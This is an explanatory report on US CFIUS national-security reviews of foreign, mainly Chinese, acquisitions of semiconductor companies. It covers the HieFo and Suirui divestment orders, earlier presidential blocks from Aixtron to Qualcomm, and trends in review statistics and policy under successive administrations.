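Even a very small sale can end in a presidential order. On April 30, 2024, EMCORE, a New Jersey company that makes navigation equipment, sold its chip business and wafer factory to HieFo. HieFo paid $2.92 million and took on some liabilities, according to EMCORE (2024). PIC Magazine's *HieFo indium phosphide fab resumes production* describes the sale as a management buyout. The factory, in Alhambra, California, restarted production that August.

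HieFo makes chips from indium phosphide, a semiconductor that can produce laser light to carry data through optical fiber. The chips go into devices that connect data centers and the equipment inside them. In a NIST (2026) press release, a Commerce Department official called this technology essential for high-speed data transmission in AI systems. The deal's low price therefore did not reflect its importance for national security.

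HieFo was a Delaware company co-founded by Genzao Zhang and Harry Moore, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer* (2026). It still counted as a foreign person because a Chinese citizen controlled it. HieFo filed with the Committee only after Treasury's team for unfiled deals investigated the purchase.

The Committee found two risks, according to the Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*. HieFo could gain access to EMCORE's intellectual property, know-how and expertise, and could divert the supply of chips away from the United States. These risks correspond to technology transfer and supply assurance in the later Risk Matrix.

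EMCORE's *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines* says the review failed because HieFo could not resolve concerns about its ownership and control. Conditions are harder to design here than for a minority investor, because the person the government wants to keep away from the technology controls the whole company.

President Trump prohibited the purchase on January 2, 2026, twenty months after it closed. His order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, gave HieFo 180 days, until July 1, to sell the assets. In the meantime, HieFo could not give outsiders access to the business or its technical information without the Committee's approval. It had to certify every week that it was complying and describe its progress toward a sale. The Committee could object to any proposed buyer within 30 days.

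On March 3, before the 180 days were up, the California chip company Semtech (2026) announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash, with no objection from the Committee. Semtech planned to hire staff and expand production at the Alhambra factory.

The price was almost twelve times what HieFo had paid for the EMCORE assets. The owners gained less than that implies, because they had also taken on liabilities and restarted the factory. Still, the sale suggests that a divestment order doesn't have to ruin the owners financially when demand for the product is strong.

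The sale addressed the supply risk more fully than the risk of technology transfer. HieFo had to transfer or destroy its copies of the intellectual property, but no order can make people forget what they learned while running the business.

### What courts can review

Courts cannot overturn the President's judgment that a deal threatens national security, but a company can challenge how the government reached that judgment. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington considered President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site. The court held that before depriving a company of its property, the government must tell it what it plans to do, share the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government can withhold classified evidence.

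This rule became central to the first lawsuit to enforce a presidential order under Section 721. The suit concerns Jupiter Systems, a California company whose video walls the US military uses. The Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter from Taiwan's Foxconn in 2020 without filing with the Committee, which asked for a notice in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026), the Committee found that a listed Chinese military company held an indirect interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors.

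On July 8, 2025, Trump gave Suirui 120 days to sell Jupiter. The Committee extended the deadline twice, to February 3, 2026, according to the Justice Department's complaint. Suirui still had not sold the company, and the government sued on February 9. The government then asked the court to put Jupiter under a receiver, an independent manager who would run the company during the case.

The government argued that the court could not review the President's findings and that Suirui's control continued to put military systems at risk. It also argued that Suirui could not raise the due process rule as a defense because, under Section 721, challenges go to the appeals court.

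Suirui and Jupiter agreed that the court could not review the President's findings, and Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms. But the companies argued that the Committee had given them only a summary of the unclassified evidence when they were entitled to the record itself. They also argued that the government had not shown that Suirui had harmed national security in the years since the purchase, and that a receiver would damage Jupiter and make it harder to sell.

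On May 26, 2026, the court appointed a receiver. It held, contrary to the government's argument, that companies can raise constitutional objections such as due process when the government sues to enforce an order. But it found that the government had treated Suirui and Jupiter fairly, because the Committee's letters had disclosed its concerns and the unclassified evidence. The court accepted that a receiver could disrupt the business, but noted that Suirui had already had ample opportunity to sell.

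The ruling was preliminary, and the companies quickly appealed (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Suirui And Jupiter Systems Appeal Injunction, Receiver Order*). If the ruling stands, a foreign owner that misses a deadline to sell can still dispute the government's procedure in court, but may lose control of the company while the case continues.

The receiver, Bradley Sharp, took over Jupiter's daily operations, and Jupiter Systems (2026) told customers that it was operating as usual. By August 9, the dispute continued and Jupiter was close to bankruptcy, according to The Wire China's *Jupiter's Descent*. The receivership may have contributed, as the companies had warned, but customers had known since July 2025 that the President considered Jupiter's owner a possible threat to national security.

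## How administrations since Obama have used CFIUS in competition with China

Since 2016, every administration has treated some Chinese acquisitions of chip technology as a national security risk. Administrations have differed more over how broadly to define that risk and how much to ease investment from allied countries.

### Obama and Aixtron

President Obama prohibited two transactions, both by Chinese-owned buyers. The first was the 2012 purchase of wind farm projects that led to the *Ralls* case. The second, in December 2016, concerned Aixtron, a German company that makes equipment for producing semiconductors.

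Fujian Grand Chip, a Chinese investment fund, had offered €670 million ($714 million) for all of Aixtron, a German company. Obama could block only the purchase of Aixtron's US business. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of a Controlling Interest in Aixtron SE* (2016) defines that business as a California subsidiary and related assets, including US patents. After Obama blocked that purchase, Grand Chip could no longer meet the conditions of its offer and dropped the entire bid, according to IndustryWeek's *Chinese Firm Scraps Aixtron Deal after US Block*.

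Treasury said Aixtron's expertise in compound semiconductors, which are used in LEDs, lasers and solar cells, also had military applications. It said the risk "cannot be resolved through mitigation", as Fortune's *Obama Bars China's Fujian From Buying Aixtron's U.S. Business* (2016) reported. The chips in the HieFo case, nine years later, were made of indium phosphide, which is also a compound semiconductor.

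The Aixtron order was the first in which a president formally used Section 721 to stop a deal before it closed, according to Covington's *President Obama Blocks Chinese Acquisition of Aixtron SE* (2016).

### Trump's first term: Lattice and Qualcomm

President Trump's first block closely followed Obama's reasoning. In September 2017 he stopped Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm with Chinese state money behind it, from buying the Oregon chip designer Lattice Semiconductor for $1.3 billion. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on President Donald J. Trump's Decision* (2017) gave four reasons:

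- the buyer might obtain Lattice's intellectual property;
- the Chinese government had a role in supporting the deal;
- the US government needed a trustworthy supply of chips;
- the US government used Lattice's products.

The administration also repeated the wording from the Aixtron case that mitigation could not resolve the risk, according to WorldECR's *President Trump stymies Chinese bid for US chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor*. Lattice had promised to use the investment to expand its American workforce from 350 to 700, but Simpson Thacher (2017) observed that this didn't persuade the administration to overlook the security concerns.

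The Qualcomm case rested on a broader idea of national security. Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore, was attempting a $117 billion hostile takeover of Qualcomm, the California company whose technology is central to mobile networks. On March 4, 2018, the Committee ordered Qualcomm to postpone a shareholder meeting that might have elected Broadcom's candidates to the board. Trump blocked the takeover eight days later, before the companies had signed a deal.

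The Committee's main public concern was that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending. It wrote that a weaker Qualcomm would "leave an opening for China to expand its influence" over the standards for 5G, the new generation of mobile networks. It named the Chinese company Huawei as a likely beneficiary, according to Dechert's *Trump Administration Blocks Broadcom's Attempted Takeover of Qualcomm*. The government had feared in the Lattice case that a buyer would take American technology, but the Broadcom case showed that an ordinary plan to cut costs could also raise national security concerns.

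In a letter to Congress, Broadcom (2018) responded by promising a $1.5 billion fund to secure American leadership in wireless technology. Trump blocked the company's bid for Qualcomm three days later.

Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS Weighs in on Broadcom Qualcomm Fight* (2018) said there was a reasonable argument that the Committee had exceeded its authority. Goodwin's *President Trump Blocks Broadcom's Bid to Take Over Qualcomm* (2018) reported speculation that the administration was using the Committee to pursue its "America-first" economic aims. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had already said in the US Treasury's *Statement by Secretary Mnuchin on the President's Decision Regarding Broadcom's Takeover Attempt* (2018) that the CFIUS process "focuses exclusively" on national security.

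The text of Section 721 supported Mnuchin's position, because it already listed US technological leadership among the factors to consider, though only leadership "in areas affecting United States national security". As the government places more commercial technologies in those areas, it becomes harder to separate security from industrial policy.

### The politics of FIRRMA and the TikTok order

The Qualcomm fight took place while Congress was considering the bill that became FIRRMA. Senator John Cornyn, a sponsor of the bill, wrote a letter about the takeover on February 26, and other members of Congress publicly urged the Committee to step in. Kirkland & Ellis thought this pressure helped bring about the March 4 order.

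Congress had paid closer attention to the Committee since 2016, mainly because of investment by companies that the Chinese government directed or funded, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2018, Trump set aside a plan for separate restrictions on Chinese investment and backed the bill instead. Congress passed it that summer as part of the annual defense bill.

In his best-known order under Section 721, Trump told ByteDance in August 2020 to give up the assets that supported TikTok in the United States, because of the personal data the app collected. The case showed that the Committee's interest in China extended beyond chips to consumer software. But the government never enforced the order, and in 2024 Congress dealt with TikTok in a separate law.

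### Biden: broader guidance and the Magnachip case

In Executive Order 14083, issued in September 2022, President Biden turned much of the reasoning from the Qualcomm case into general guidance. He directed the Committee to consider a deal's effects on supply chains, technological leadership, cybersecurity and sensitive data, and listed microelectronics and artificial intelligence among the most important technologies.

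The order also directed the Committee to consider investment trends across an industry. Several foreign purchases of small chip suppliers might together pose a risk that is hard to see in any one of them. The order did not expand the Committee's jurisdiction, and the Congressional Research Service still lists the order's practical effect on reviews as an open question for Congress.

Biden prohibited two deals, neither involving chips. One was a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency company's purchase of land near an Air Force base, and the other was the proposed sale of US Steel. But the Committee stopped at least one large chip takeover during his presidency without an order from him.

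In March 2021, the Chinese private equity firm Wise Road Capital agreed to buy Magnachip for about $1.4 billion. Magnachip designs and makes display chips in South Korea. It was incorporated in Delaware and listed in New York, but had few operations in the United States. The companies had not filed with the Committee, which asked them to do so and then ordered them not to close the deal. In August it told them that the deal posed national security risks and that it had found no conditions that would resolve them. They abandoned the deal in December.

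The Magnachip deal does not appear in any list of presidential prohibitions, although the result for the buyer was the same as if the president had blocked it. Counting only presidential orders would therefore make Biden look more permissive on Chinese chip deals than he was.

### Trump's second term: sorting investors by their ties to China

On February 21, 2025, Trump issued a memorandum, the America First Investment Policy, directing agencies to ease investment from allies and restrict it from adversaries. Restrictions on investment in sensitive American businesses are to ease in proportion to an investor's "verifiable distance and independence" from China's investment and technology-acquisition practices (Jenner & Block, *The America First Investment Policy In Practice*, 2026). Earlier administrations had also treated Chinese buyers with more suspicion than Japanese ones, but this policy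 made the difference explicit.

Under this policy, a Japanese company could improve its position by showing that no Chinese partner has access to its technology. A company with a research center in China might do less well, even if it is from an allied country. The memorandum also directs agencies to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from adversary countries, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50*.

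Treasury launched a pilot of the Known Investor Program in 2025 to create the "fast track" that the memorandum promised. Jenner & Block wrote in February 2026 that the fast track was not yet in place. The program's mixed early results may reflect a limit in its design. Covington notes that the Committee already knows many of the investors who file repeatedly, and that it must still examine each American business they want to buy. Knowing the investor helps the Committee assess the threat, but doesn't help it assess the vulnerability of a particular chip designer.

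The science and technology strategy of August 2026 moved the policy further toward technology competition. It instructs the Committee to "consider U.S. technology leadership in assessing risks", including whether a technology has feasible military uses. Lattice's promise of new jobs would still be a weak argument, but a buyer that would bring missing manufacturing skills to an American chip company could now cite the strategy in support of the deal.

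Under the strategy, the administration will also encourage allies to restrict their companies' investments in China, and may treat such restrictions as evidence of "verifiable distance". The Committee's treatment of an investor could then depend partly on the laws of the investor's home country.

The Assistant Secretary for Investment Security also leads the outbound program, which limits American investment in Chinese technology. Biden created the program by executive order in 2023, its rules took effect in January 2025, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Treasury received about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The rule proposed in that document on October 22, 2026, would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major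 Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) confirms. Under the current rules, restrictions depend on an AI system's purpose and the computing power used to train it. Rhodium Group says the proposal drops those tests because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models. Comments are due by December 7, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027.

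### How much has changed

Presidents have blocked four chip deals. Obama blocked one, and Trump blocked two in his first term and one in his second. Across all industries, nine of the eleven buyers that presidents have blocked had Chinese owners. The other two were Broadcom and Nippon Steel.

These few cases suggest limited continuity between Obama and Trump, who both stopped Chinese buyers from acquiring chip technology with military or government uses and gave similar reasons. The Qualcomm order fits that pattern less well, and Biden's record has to be judged from cases that never reached him for a decision.

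Filing data give a broader picture. The table uses figures from CFIUS, grouped by administration.

| Period | Notices | Investigated | Withdrawn during investigation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016, Obama's last year | 172 | 46% | 12% |
| 2017–2020, Trump | 884 | 60% | 22% |
| 2021–2024, Biden | 1,000 | 54% | 27% |
| 2025, Trump | 207 | 55% | 28% |

During Trump's first term, the share of notices that the Committee investigated fell from 71% in 2017 and 2018 to 48% in 2019 and 2020. FIRRMA probably caused part of this drop by lengthening the initial review from 30 to 45 days, which gave staff more time to finish cases without an investigation.

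The share has stayed between 55% and 57% each year since 2022. Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) likewise concludes that the Committee's work continued without major changes from Biden to Trump. But these figures cover investors from every country, so tougher treatment of Chinese buyers could be offset by easier treatment of allies.

Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country. They filed 26 in 2024 and 33 in 2023. But when CFIUS counts each deal only once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada lead, so many of the Chinese notices must be repeat filings for deals that took a long time to resolve. Chinese investors also filed only five of the 140 declarations, which suggests that few of them expect a quick clearance.

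Chinese buyers were involved in eight of the 166 cases concerning American critical technology companies in 2025. Kirkland & Ellis points out that the number was 16 in 2024 and that eight is close to the levels of 2022 and 2023, so the drop isn't evidence of a new trend. Japan had the most such cases, with 20, followed by France with 16 and Israel with 15. Most of the Committee's critical technology cases thus involve buyers from friendly countries, even though most of the deals that presidents have blocked involved China.

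Notices to CFIUS involving makers of semiconductors and other electronic components fell from 16 in 2023 to four in 2024, then rose to 17 in 2025. Latham & Watkins calls the 2025 increase a surge, though 2024 looks like the unusual year. The figures include refilings and do not show how many buyers were Chinese.

These numbers can't show how much FIRRMA itself reduced Chinese investment or made it harder for American startups to raise money. They leave out deals that investors gave up before filing. China also began restricting its companies' foreign acquisitions in late 2016, almost two years before FIRRMA, so simply comparing investment before and after FIRRMA would overstate the law's effect. A sound estimate would need to compare startups in the sensitive fields the law covers with similar startups outside them.

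### Criticisms of the Committee's approach

Some members of Congress worry that Chinese companies can still avoid the Committee's review by starting new operations in the United States or investing in emerging technologies that the law does not yet cover. They also want a strategy for Chinese state-directed investment as a whole, while the Committee mostly judges one deal at a time. Biden's instruction to look at industry trends partly addressed this criticism, but it applies only to deals the Committee can already review. A broader law would give the Committee more work at a time when it has lost experienced staff.

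Investors from allied countries, by contrast, complain about delays. Companies withdrew and refiled 25% of notices in 2025, up from 20% in 2024 and 18% in 2023. Latham & Watkins describes 2025 review timelines as the longest and least predictable in the program's history, and blames refilings, extensions and government shutdowns. Delays can especially hurt a startup that needs money to finish a chip design, because it may run short of cash before the Committee decides.

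Some investors may have expected more from the America First Investment Policy than they got. Between 2024 and 2025, the combined number of declarations from French, German, Singaporean and South Korean investors rose by 24, but CFIUS cleared only one more declaration overall.

The administration can reply that the Committee cleared 67% of cases within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when shutdowns paused the deadlines. Foreign direct investment in the United States also rose from $151 billion to roughly $227 billion in 2025, according to official figures cited by Latham & Watkins. That makes it hard to argue that the Committee is driving away foreign capital in general. But the total is weak evidence about small chip companies, and many other things affect it, including trade policy and a few very large deals.

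Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel is the case that best supports the charge of political influence. The two companies agreed on the deal in December 2023. In March 2024, months before the Committee's process ended, Biden said that US Steel should remain American-owned. He blocked the sale in January 2025. Trump had also promised during his campaign to stop it, but after returning to office he ordered a new review. In June 2025 he let the purchase go ahead under a national security agreement that gives the government rights in US Steel, including a say over plant closures and any move of its headquarters.

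The buyer came from a close ally, and the threat it posed had not obviously changed between January and June. The reversal is easier to defend on the grounds that the terms had changed. If the danger was that a foreign owner might reduce American steel production, government rights over plant closures address it. But that doesn't explain why Biden could not have accepted similar terms, and both presidents had taken public positions before the Committee finished its work.

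Kirkland & Ellis warns against treating the U.S. Steel case as a template, because it involved an unusually public dispute, a lawsuit and a change of president. Chip companies have some reason to accept that advice. The published reasons for the Aixtron, Lattice and HieFo orders all identify technology that a Chinese owner might obtain, and none of those deals was as politically important as the sale of U.S. Steel in an election year. Politics is more likely to affect a deal for a company as prominent as Qualcomm, particularly when the government's main concern is how it expects the buyer to run the business.
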